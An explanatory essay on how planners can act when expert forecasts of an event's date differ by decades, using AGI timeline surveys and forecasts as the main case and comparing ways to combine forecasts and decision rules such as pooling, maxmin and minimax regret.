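# How to decide when expert forecasts of a date differ by decades

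## What does it mean for experts to disagree by decades?

Governments, companies and charities often have to prepare for events whose dates nobody knows. Coastal engineers want to know when the sea will be a metre higher, health ministries when the next severe pandemic will begin, and AI regulators when machines will match people at most mental work. Well-informed people give answers that differ by decades. Planners must still choose what to do now, even though a measure that suits an early date may be wasteful if the event comes late, and the experts may still disagree after the time to choose has passed.

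The arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work, is a well-documented case of such disagreement. Many people have forecast when it will happen, and they revise their forecasts often. These forecasts, which writers on AI call *timelines*, differ by twenty years or more.

### A forecast is a spread of dates

A single year is of little use to a planner, because a forecaster who answers "2045" may be almost sure of it or may think 2035 and 2070 nearly as likely. A probability distribution over dates is more informative, since it gives, for any year, the chance that the event will have happened by then. The *median* is the year when that chance reaches 50%. The *80% interval* runs from the year when it reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%. If the event may never happen, the chance never reaches 100%, and the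 interval may have no upper end.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, collects forecasts in this form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI there means a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standard of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. And running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same article has a different wording, under which the system must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

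Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. Panellists then gave dates assuming this happens, and the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, also answered 80%, with a median year of 2047.

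The assumption matters because the experts' median views put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%. Someone who held exactly those views would put the chance at 20% by 2039 (a quarter of 80%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. For that person, AGI becomes more likely than not in the later 2050s, and the 80% interval extends beyond 2100 because there is a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives after that year or never. These figures are approximate, since the panellist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the next.

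### One expert's doubt and the distance between experts

If one expert is certain the date is 2030 and another is certain it is 2060, their average is 2045. At least one of them is wrong, and further evidence might show a planner which. If both experts instead think every year from 2030 to 2060 is equally likely, the average is still 2045, but they agree completely, so the planner can't narrow the range by siding with one of them.

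Real panels show both uncertainty within each forecaster and disagreement between forecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, using all the questions from LEAP's first three waves that let panellists express uncertainty. Each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between forecasters for 51%. As an example of individual uncertainty, the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, but gave a one-in-four chance that the figure would be below 9%. As an example of disagreement, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

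LEAP's three AGI dates show only the first kind. They are medians of the panellists' separate answers, so they describe how unsure a typical panellist is, not how far apart the panellists are. A panel in which everybody answered 2050 could publish the same median as one whose answers ran from 2028 to 2095. An older survey gives some idea of how much disagreement such medians can hide. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* examines AI researchers' 2023 answers about the automation of human work. The middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. These ranges are estimates, because no respondent answered about those two years directly, but the split is still wide, since a quarter of respondents thought the chance of automation by 2048 was negligible and another quarter thought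 automation by then was probable. AI Impacts advises against reporting only the year at which the chance reaches 50%, and recommends giving at least two points on the distribution.

### The earliest current forecasts

Much earlier dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They forecast successive milestones in AI capability, most of them less demanding than LEAP's AGI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, gives dates for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

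By November the group had revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

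Later the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower change. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they mainly disagree about an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
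|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
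| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI above any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI above any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The forecasts of 2027 and 2050 are for different achievements, so the 23 years between them don't measure how far the experts disagree. It is fairer to compare Kokotajlo's better-than-even chance before 2029 with the panel's 2050, since both are for AI that outperforms skilled people across the board. Those forecasts still differ by about two decades. Erdil, the cautious one in the conversation, gives the explosion about the same probability before 2029 as a typical LEAP panellist gives AGI by 2039.

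### Why the dates differ

Some of the gap comes from how the event is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey that asked AI researchers about two targets. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which on RAND's reading also requires the economy to put the machines to work. These medians are 69 years apart, though they came from the same researchers. Rephrasing a question can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

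Forecast dates can also differ because the forecasts attach different conditions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made explicit that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. LEAP's question contains no such assumption, so a panellist who expects strict regulation, or a long wait before a system is cheap enough and on sale, should give a later date even if she agrees with Kokotajlo about the technology.

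Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement remains even when experts use the same definitions and information, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different views. This is their judgement from the literature, and they don't estimate how much of the disagreement remains. The LEAP results give it some support, because disagreement between panellists made up half of the variation even though they all answered the same written questions. However, most of those questions were not about the date of AGI.

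A second reason forecasts differ is that experts make them at different times, with different evidence. The AI Futures group changed its forecast in November because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. The LEAP panellists had answered six months earlier. They had also forecast METR's *80% time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Some of the difference between the May and November forecasts may therefore be due to evidence that the panel did not have.

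People who share the same evidence still need a model of progress to extend it into the future. The AI Futures Project publishes a simple one, which assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady pace, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival in the spring of 2028. But nobody can measure the present speed-up well, and if it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, the same formula needs nearly nine doublings and puts the arrival two years later, in the spring of 2030.

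Forecasters who build a model together can still make different forecasts. With one set of inputs, the fuller version of the group's model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland pushed his own dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods of extrapolation agreed, and he moved his forecast a month earlier.

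Adjustments of that size produce gaps of months or a few years. Gaps of decades require a more basic disagreement, such as the one Erdil identifies in the conversation with Patel, over whether there will be a software-only singularity. In that scenario, better AI systems make AI research more efficient with a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed stock of data, the resulting systems improve it further, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. A forecaster who expects the loop puts most of her probability in the next few years, while one who doubts it spreads hers over several decades. Their medians are therefore far apart even though, as both men accept, their probabilities for the loop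 are not so different.

Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. Murphy and colleagues found that heads of the leading AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, while the average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, the one closest to those predictions. The differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant, so profession alone does not explain much of the disagreement. Self-selection may explain more of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggested to Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them.

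The recent record does not favour discounting the company leaders' forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are evidence against treating the panel's 2050 as the neutral figure. Because they cover a short period and only near-term progress, they are much weaker evidence on whether the feedback loop will run.

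### Why the dispute may outlast the decision

To see when such a dispute matters, one needs a few terms from decision theory. The planner chooses an *action*, for instance passing a licensing law for AI now or leaving it for later. The *outcome* is what then happens, including the year in which AGI arrives, if it ever does. Each action has a *loss* for each possible year: money spent too soon, say, or harm that a working law would have prevented. Given a single distribution over dates, the planner can weight the losses by their probabilities and add them up:

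expected loss of action *a* = Σ *p*(*t*) × *L*(*a*, *t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that the event happens in year *t*, *L*(*a*, *t*) is the loss from action *a* if it happens that year, and the sum includes a term for the event never happening. The standard advice is to take the action with the smallest expected loss, counting delay as an action with its own losses.

The formula requires one *p*(*t*), but Kokotajlo, Erdil and the LEAP panel supply several. A situation in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or probabilities is usually called *deep uncertainty*. The planner often cannot wait for agreement because of *lead time*, the time between deciding on a measure and having it in working order. Suppose a government needs six years to legislate for an AI inspectorate, recruit its staff and train them. If it starts at the end of 2026, the inspectorate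 opens at the end of 2032. That is years too late if Kokotajlo is right, but probably early enough if the typical panellist is.

Six years may well not be enough for the experts to converge. Sarma and colleagues warn that the uncertainty may not resolve before consequential decisions fall due. They say the field has few means of resolving it, since it has no stock of past AGI forecasts that have come due and could show who is well calibrated, and models often saturate a benchmark within two years of its release. If 2029 passes without AGI, that will count heavily against the earliest dates, but it will hardly help anyone choose between 2040 and 2065. Someone who expects a late date may not be decisively refuted until AGI arrives, and by then a measure that takes six years to put in place will be six years late. Even then the argument could continue, since LEAP's test for the arrival of AGI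 is that more than half of its panellists agree it has happened.

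## Why not average the forecasts and plan for the middle date?

A planner who has to act before the experts agree can combine their forecasts. The simplest way is to take the midpoint, so if one expert says 2030 and another says 2060, the planner uses 2045. Averaging generally has a good record in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, reports that the median of the participants' answers beat individual participants by about one standard deviation in accuracy. But "averaging" can mean several calculations, and they give very different results when the dates are decades apart.

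### Dates, quantiles and probabilities

Suppose two experts give the forecasts in the first two rows of this table.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 2027 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Late expert | 2049 | 2060 | 2080 |
| Average of the two rows | 2038 | 2045 | 2058 |

*Averaging dates* takes one date from each expert, here the median, and gives 2045 with no indication of how uncertain that date is. *Averaging quantiles* does the same at every level of probability, as in the bottom row. (A quantile is the date by which the chance reaches a given level, so the median is the 50% quantile.) *Pooling probabilities* averages the chances that the experts give for the event happening by a fixed date. For example, the early expert gives a 90% chance by 2036 and the late expert almost none, so the pooled chance is about 45%.

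The results differ most between 2036 and 2049. The early expert gives only a 10% chance to all the years after 2036, and the late expert gives only 10% to all the years before 2049, so the pooled distribution puts at most 10% on the years in between. The averaged quantiles put more than 40% there, so a planner who used them would prepare largely for a period in which both experts think the event is unlikely. The pooled distribution has a peak around each expert's date and a trough between them. Its median also falls in that trough, so a planner who pools the forecasts and then plans for the median has the same problem.

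Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with two bell-shaped predictions of an epidemic, one centred on 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10 and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their quantiles gives a bell curve centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. As the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes, averaging the quantiles of bell curves always gives a single bell curve. Pooling gives the same mean but a wider spread:

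variance of the pool = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The variance here is 62.5 + 100 = 162.5, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 12.7. The 100 comes from disagreement between the predictions, and averaging quantiles leaves it out. That would be a large omission for the LEAP panel, where disagreement made up half the variation.

It is sometimes right to leave the disagreement between forecasts out of the combined forecast. Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on why the predictions differ. If they are noisy estimates of the same thing, the differences are like sampling error and ought to cancel. But a planner should keep the predictions separate if they come from rival accounts of how the world works. The group tested this with four simulated epidemic models, two assuming that immunity wears off and two assuming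 that it lasts. Annual cases were between 500 and 1,000 if the outbreak died out and between 1,500 and 2,000 if the disease persisted. Averaging the models' quantiles produced a peak between 1,000 and 1,500, where neither outcome lay, and averaging their probabilities instead scored better against 84% of simulated observations. For the worst week of the outbreak, which hardly depended on immunity, averaging quantiles scored better against 54% of observations.

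The dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil over a software-only singularity looks more like the dispute over immunity, because the date depends on whether the feedback loop occurs. So a planner has little reason to treat their dates as two noisy estimates of a date in between.

The *logarithmic pool*, a popular alternative, averages the logarithms of the probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains its appeal with a monster that may be under any of three beds. If two experts each check a different bed and find nothing, the logarithmic pool makes it almost certain that the monster is under the third, while the ordinary pool gives that bed just under 50%. So the method suits experts who have looked somewhere and ruled it out. With dates, however, it can bring back the middle year. Take two bell curves of equal width, centred on 2030 and 2060. The logarithm of each falls with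 the squared distance from its centre, and the average of the squared distances is

½[(*t* − 2030)² + (*t* − 2060)²] = (*t* − 2045)² + 225

The logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on 2045, as wide as each expert's own curve. But neither expert has examined the other's date and ruled it out.

Tests on real forecasts give pooling some support. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the methods on 49 studies of expert judgement. A standard statistical test rejected the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 28 of the studies and the equally weighted pools in two. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, which examines professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, argues that the narrower forecast produced by averaging quantiles can be better. Pools come out too wide when each expert's probabilities are already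 reliable, so *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report this problem in short-range epidemic forecasts. For longer-range forecasts of COVID-19, where the models were more often overconfident, a pool that left out extreme values did best. Long range in epidemiology means months, so this is weak evidence about forecasts of events decades away.

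### An invented example

For example, a country might have to prepare for an event that will come in either year 5 or year 35. One expert is sure of year 5, another is sure of year 35, and the average of their dates is year 20. The table shows the loss from each of the government's four options, counting both spending and harm, in arbitrary units.

| Action | Loss if the event is early (year 5) | Loss if the event is late (year 35) |
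|---|---|---|
| Build now | 30 | 50 |
| Be ready for year 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Wait | 100 | 15 |
| Staged plan | 45 | 25 |

Building everything now gives the best protection against an early event, but if the event is late, the country has to maintain and replace the equipment for thirty years. Waiting avoids that expense but would be disastrous if the event came early. Under the staged plan, the government does the slow or cheap parts now, such as design and legislation, and completes the rest when warning comes.

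Planning for the average date means being ready by year 20, which is never better than waiting. If the event comes in year 5, the country has no working protection under either plan and loses 100. If it comes in year 35, the country has finished fifteen years too soon and loses 30 instead of 15, because it paid extra to be safe in year 20, when neither expert expects the event.

A government can pool the forecasts by working out each plan's loss at each expert's date and then averaging the losses. With equal weight on each expert, the staged plan has an expected loss of ½ × 45 + ½ × 25 = 35, compared with 40 for building now and 57.5 for waiting. The plan for year 20, which comes from averaging the dates instead, has the highest expected loss, at 65.

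Planning for the mean date would make sense if the harm grew with the square of the error, so that being thirty years too early or too late did four times as much harm as being off by fifteen. Protection against disasters rarely works this way. For example, a flood wall finished a year late can be as useless as one finished fifteen years late.

### Discount rates, and what the experts disagree about

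Economists faced the same problem with discount rates. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a planner marks down future benefits to compare them with present costs. Because it compounds, a small difference in the rate makes a huge difference to the present value of benefits a century away. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) used the opinions of 2,160 economists on the rate for projects to counter climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, according to *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014).

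Suppose there are only two opinions, 1% and 7%. They average 4%, and at that rate £1 million due in 100 years is worth about £18,000 today. But the same sum is worth about £368,000 at 1% and £900 at 7%, and the average of those values is about £184,000, ten times as much. The single rate that would produce it is about 1.7%:

−ln[(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁷) / 2] / 100 ≈ 0.017

As in this calculation, Weitzman averaged the economists' discount factors, the fractions by which they would multiply a future pound. After a century the 7% opinion adds almost nothing to the average, so the lower rate dominates and the effective rate falls with time. With these two opinions, the effective rate is 2.8% over 30 years and 1.2% over 400. By 2014 the British, French, Norwegian and Danish governments all recommended declining rates. However, Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, objects that no social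 preference within the standard expected-utility framework supports Weitzman's rule in general.

Freeman and Groom make a different objection. Weitzman asked economists which rate "should be used", which they could take as a request for either an ethical judgement about future generations or a forecast of interest rates. If the answers were ethical judgements, asking more economists would only measure the disagreement more precisely, and a steep decline is defensible, though still contentious because majority voting, for example, could pick the median rate. If they were forecasts, every economist was estimating the same unknown number, and the errors partly cancel. For *n* independent, unbiased forecasters whose errors have variance σ², the planner's uncertainty about the true rate has a variance of only σ²/*n*. With so many respondents, the effective rate would hardly decline.

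Economists are not independent of one another, so Freeman and Groom replace *n* with an *effective number of independent experts*. Even if the survey contained only as much information as twelve independent forecasts, the rate for 400 years would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. Weitzman's method makes the estimated social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne, three times as high as in the twelve-expert case.

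The date of AGI is a matter of fact once everyone accepts a definition. (Disagreements about values belong in the loss table, in how bad a loss of 100 is.) Freeman and Groom's argument would therefore favour trusting the average of many timelines and discarding most of the spread if forecasters' errors were independent and scattered around the true date. That is doubtful for AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, observes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though their techniques work well in other fields, so their errors have tended to go in the same direction. And if many late dates depend on the belief that the feedback loop won't run, they would all be wrong if it did. A large panel may therefore contain only a handful of effectively independent opinions.

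### One broad distribution

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should have a distribution broad enough to include both short and long timelines. One reason is that experts disagree. A forecaster who gives a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see the matter more clearly, though among equals that should happen about half the time. The other reason is that many experts already have broad distributions. When Ord wrote, for example, Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

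Ord also reproduces forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2023 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord suggests that pooling the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner. Ord's own forecast is for a different event, AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median for that is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

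This overlap weakens one objection to the middle date. A pool of forecasts like these may have a single early peak and a long tail, with no trough, so that a year such as 2038 is not especially unlikely. The middle date is still a bad target, because preparations that finish at the median date have a 50% chance of being too late. Planning for the most likely date is no better. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong period.

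Ord warns that a broad distribution is easy to abuse. A minister who hears that experts can't rule out any date in a wide range may pick a convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts also find it credible that it won't. He wants plans that account for the whole range, including some hedging against an early arrival.

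None of this determines the exact shape of the distribution. The argument about equally well-informed people holds only if the forecasters are equally well informed, and a planner who trusts one group more can give that group's forecasts more weight when pooling them.

### Have some forecasters earned more weight?

Some decision rules don't use weights, but a planner who pools the forecasts needs them. How precise they must be depends on the decision. In the invented example, if *p* is the weight on the early expert, the expected loss is 50 − 20*p* for building now, 15 + 85*p* for waiting and 25 + 20*p* for the staged plan. The staged plan is best whenever *p* is between about 15% and 62.5%, so people who weight the experts quite differently can still agree on it.

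A planner who starts from equal weights is much closer to the upper limit than to the lower one. New evidence would favour building now if it were more than 5/3 times as probable on the early expert's view as on the late expert's, since that would raise *p* above 62.5%. To favour waiting, it would have to be more than 5.5 times as probable on the late expert's view.

Todd's scoring of AI forecasts, published in October 2026, is evidence for giving more weight to the early dates. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd was more bullish than most, but even he forecast in 2025 that AI would take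 until 2030 to score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems. It had reached 94% by September 2026. Overall progress has run at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts Todd examined. When company leaders promised something in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen.

However, a forecaster who is right about benchmarks can still be wrong about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the 2025 predictions of 421 people, most of them fairly junior. Those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, perhaps because people can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Erdil and Lifland, for example, disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. If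 both expected high scores, the scores are not evidence for one over the other, and the weights given to their forecasts should not change. The researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a famous mathematical problem have less of an excuse, because they seem to have been wrong about what AI would be able to do.

The 2022 tournament gives another reason for caution. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, and participants' accuracy on those had almost no correlation with their views of long-run risks. The long-run questions concerned catastrophes by 2100, not the arrival of AGI, but planners face the same difficulty, since short-run accuracy doesn't show whose long-run forecast to trust.

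Scored forecasts over decades would be a better guide, but few exist. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to assess. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored judgements that political forecasters made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders, so an advantage on one long-range question may not extend to another.

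The recent record therefore justifies giving early dates somewhat more weight than a panel such as LEAP does, but it doesn't show how much more. In the invented example, no current track record is good enough to show whether a government should raise the early expert's weight from 50% to 60% or to 70%. The government should still choose the staged plan at 60%, but it should build now at 70%.

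## Which rule should choose when the experts' probabilities cannot be merged?

If no track record settles how much weight each expert deserves, a planner may have to act on several probabilities at once. Before choosing a rule for this, it helps to check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose again that the event will come to the invented country in year 5 or year 35, but that neither expert is certain which. One gives the early date a 20% chance and the other gives it 60%, which is roughly how far apart Erdil and Kokotajlo are on an intelligence explosion before 2029.

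The experts' probabilities, 20% and 60%, both fall within the range of about 15% to 62.5% in which the staged plan is best, so both experts should recommend it. At 20%, the staged plan loses 29, compared with 32 for waiting and 46 for building now. At 60%, it loses 37, compared with 38 for building now and 66 for waiting. The government can go ahead with the plan before the experts agree on the date.

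This range is only as reliable as the loss estimates used to calculate it. If the staged plan's loss from an early event were 50 instead of 45, the upper limit would fall to about 56%, and the 60% expert would switch to building now. That expert would not object strongly to the staged plan, though, because its expected loss would be 40, compared with 38 for building now. So when an expert's probability falls outside the range, the planner should also ask how much worse that expert thinks the plan is.

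Now suppose the staged plan is unavailable, perhaps because parliament will fund the whole project or nothing.

| Action | Expected loss at a 20% chance of early | Expected loss at a 60% chance of early |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 46 | 38 |
| Wait | 32 | 66 |

Building is better if the chance of an early event is above one in three. The experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, so the planner needs a rule for deciding whether to build.

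### Four rules

The standard rule is to pool the probabilities and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. With equal weights the pooled chance is 40%, so the expected loss is 42 from building and 49 from waiting. The weights don't have to be exact, because building is better whenever the 60% expert gets more than a third of the weight.

A planner who can't defend any weights can use *maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from a set of axioms in 1989. It gives an action *f* the value

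*J*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of ∫ *u*(*f*) d*P*

Here *u* is the utility of an outcome, and *C* is the set of probability distributions that the planner takes seriously. The planner finds each action's lowest expected utility across these distributions and chooses the action for which it is highest. With losses instead of utilities, the planner chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The worst-case expected loss is 46 for building (if the 20% expert is right) and 66 for waiting (if the 60% expert is right), so the planner builds. One of the axioms, *uncertainty aversion*, requires that if two actions are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, so the planner never objects to hedging between them.

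*Minimax regret*, which writers usually credit to the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each action with the best one for what actually happened. The economist Charles Manski is its main advocate in public policy. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, writes the rule as

min over *c* of max over *s* of [max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)]

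where *w* is welfare, *s* is a possible state of the world, *c* is the action under assessment and *d* is any available action. The expression in square brackets is the regret. If the event is early, building has no regret and waiting has a regret of 70. If it is late, building has a regret of 35 and waiting has none. The largest possible regret is therefore 35 for building and 70 for waiting, and the planner builds.

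That calculation uses no probabilities, but a planner who wants to keep the experts' forecasts can treat each one as a state and compare expected losses. Building then has a regret of 14 if the 20% expert is right, and waiting has a regret of 28 if the 60% expert is right, so the planner again builds.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer a rule that lies between pooling and maxmin:

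*V*(*f*) = E_μ[φ(E_π *u*(*f*))]

The planner calculates the expected utility under each expert's probabilities π, transforms each result with a function φ, and then averages the transformed results using weights μ. If φ is a straight line, this is the same as pooling. If φ bends downwards, the planner marks down any action that looks good to one expert and bad to another, an attitude called *ambiguity aversion*. Maxmin is the extreme case of infinite aversion.

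One simple version squares each expert's expected loss before averaging. With equal weights, and after taking the square root to return to the original units, the result is 42.2 for building and 51.9 for waiting. The planner now builds if the 60% expert has more than about 27% of the weight, compared with a third under pooling. Klibanoff and colleagues give a reason for such caution. A guess that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed is much less solid than a 20% chance in a lottery with known odds, so a sensible person might want to treat it more warily.

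The four rules agree here because missing an early event causes such a large loss. They can disagree if building causes a larger loss. The table also shows a second case, in which building loses 60 whether the event is early or late. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Build now | Wait | Build now, if expensive | Wait, if building is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool with equal weights | 42 | 49 | 60 | 49 |
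| Maxmin | 46 | 66 | 60 | 66 |
| Minimax regret, by date | 35 | 70 | 45 | 40 |
| Minimax regret, by expert | 14 | 28 | 28 | 6 |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, squared losses | 42.2 | 51.9 | 60 | 51.9 |

In the expensive case, only the maxmin planner builds. Building saves 6 if the 60% expert is right but wastes 28 if the 20% expert is right, and the maxmin planner ignores that waste. Manski (2026) has this kind of result in mind when he objects to the "extreme conservatism" of maximin in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*.

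Some measures can be divided. If the country consists of many similar districts, the government can build in some and wait in others. A planner who minimises expected loss has no reason to do this, since whichever action is better for one district is better for all of them. But a planner who minimises regret would split, because with the original losses, building in two-thirds of the districts cuts the largest possible regret from 35 to about 23. A maxmin planner would also split, building in about 81% of the districts, because the loss is then about 43 whenever the event comes. Manski makes the same argument for giving different treatments to similar patients when nobody knows which treatment is better, since splitting patients limits the damage from either mistake.

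### Climate models and discount rates

The best-developed application of minimax regret to disagreeing experts is in climate policy. Climate scientists usually average the projections of several models, but they have no agreed method for weighting the models. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing partial identification in climate modeling and policy analysis*, propose looking for a policy with a small maximum regret across all the models, without weighting them, and test the idea on six climate models. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, add the dispute over discount rates, allowing any whole-number rate from 1% to 7%.

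The six models and seven rates make 42 combinations. The most sensitive model predicts about 55% more warming than the least sensitive one for the same emissions. For each combination, the group worked out the path of emission cuts that minimises the total discounted cost of the cuts and of climate damage. They then calculated the regret of each path, and of doing nothing, under each of the 42 combinations. They repeated this for nine settings of the cost of cutting emissions and the severity of the damage.

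In all nine settings, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was a path designed for a discount rate of 2% and for one of the three most sensitive climate models. In seven of them, this policy kept peak warming less than 2°C above the 1900–10 level even if the most sensitive model was right. The two exceptions, at 2.2°C and 2.7°C, were both settings in which cutting emissions was most expensive.

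The answer came out near the low end of the range because doing nothing is a much larger mistake if the discount rate is low. In one illustration, DeCanio and colleagues find that at a 5% rate doing nothing costs 0.79% of the present value of future world output, while the best policy costs 0.51%. At a 1% rate doing nothing costs 42% and the best policy 3.5%. A planner who wants to avoid the largest regret therefore has to guard mainly against the low rates being right. Part of this effect comes from measuring regret as a present value, since the same loss repeated every year forever has a present value seven times as large at 1% as at 7%. The low rates would have a large influence even if nobody thought them especially likely, much as they do when Weitzman averages discount factors.

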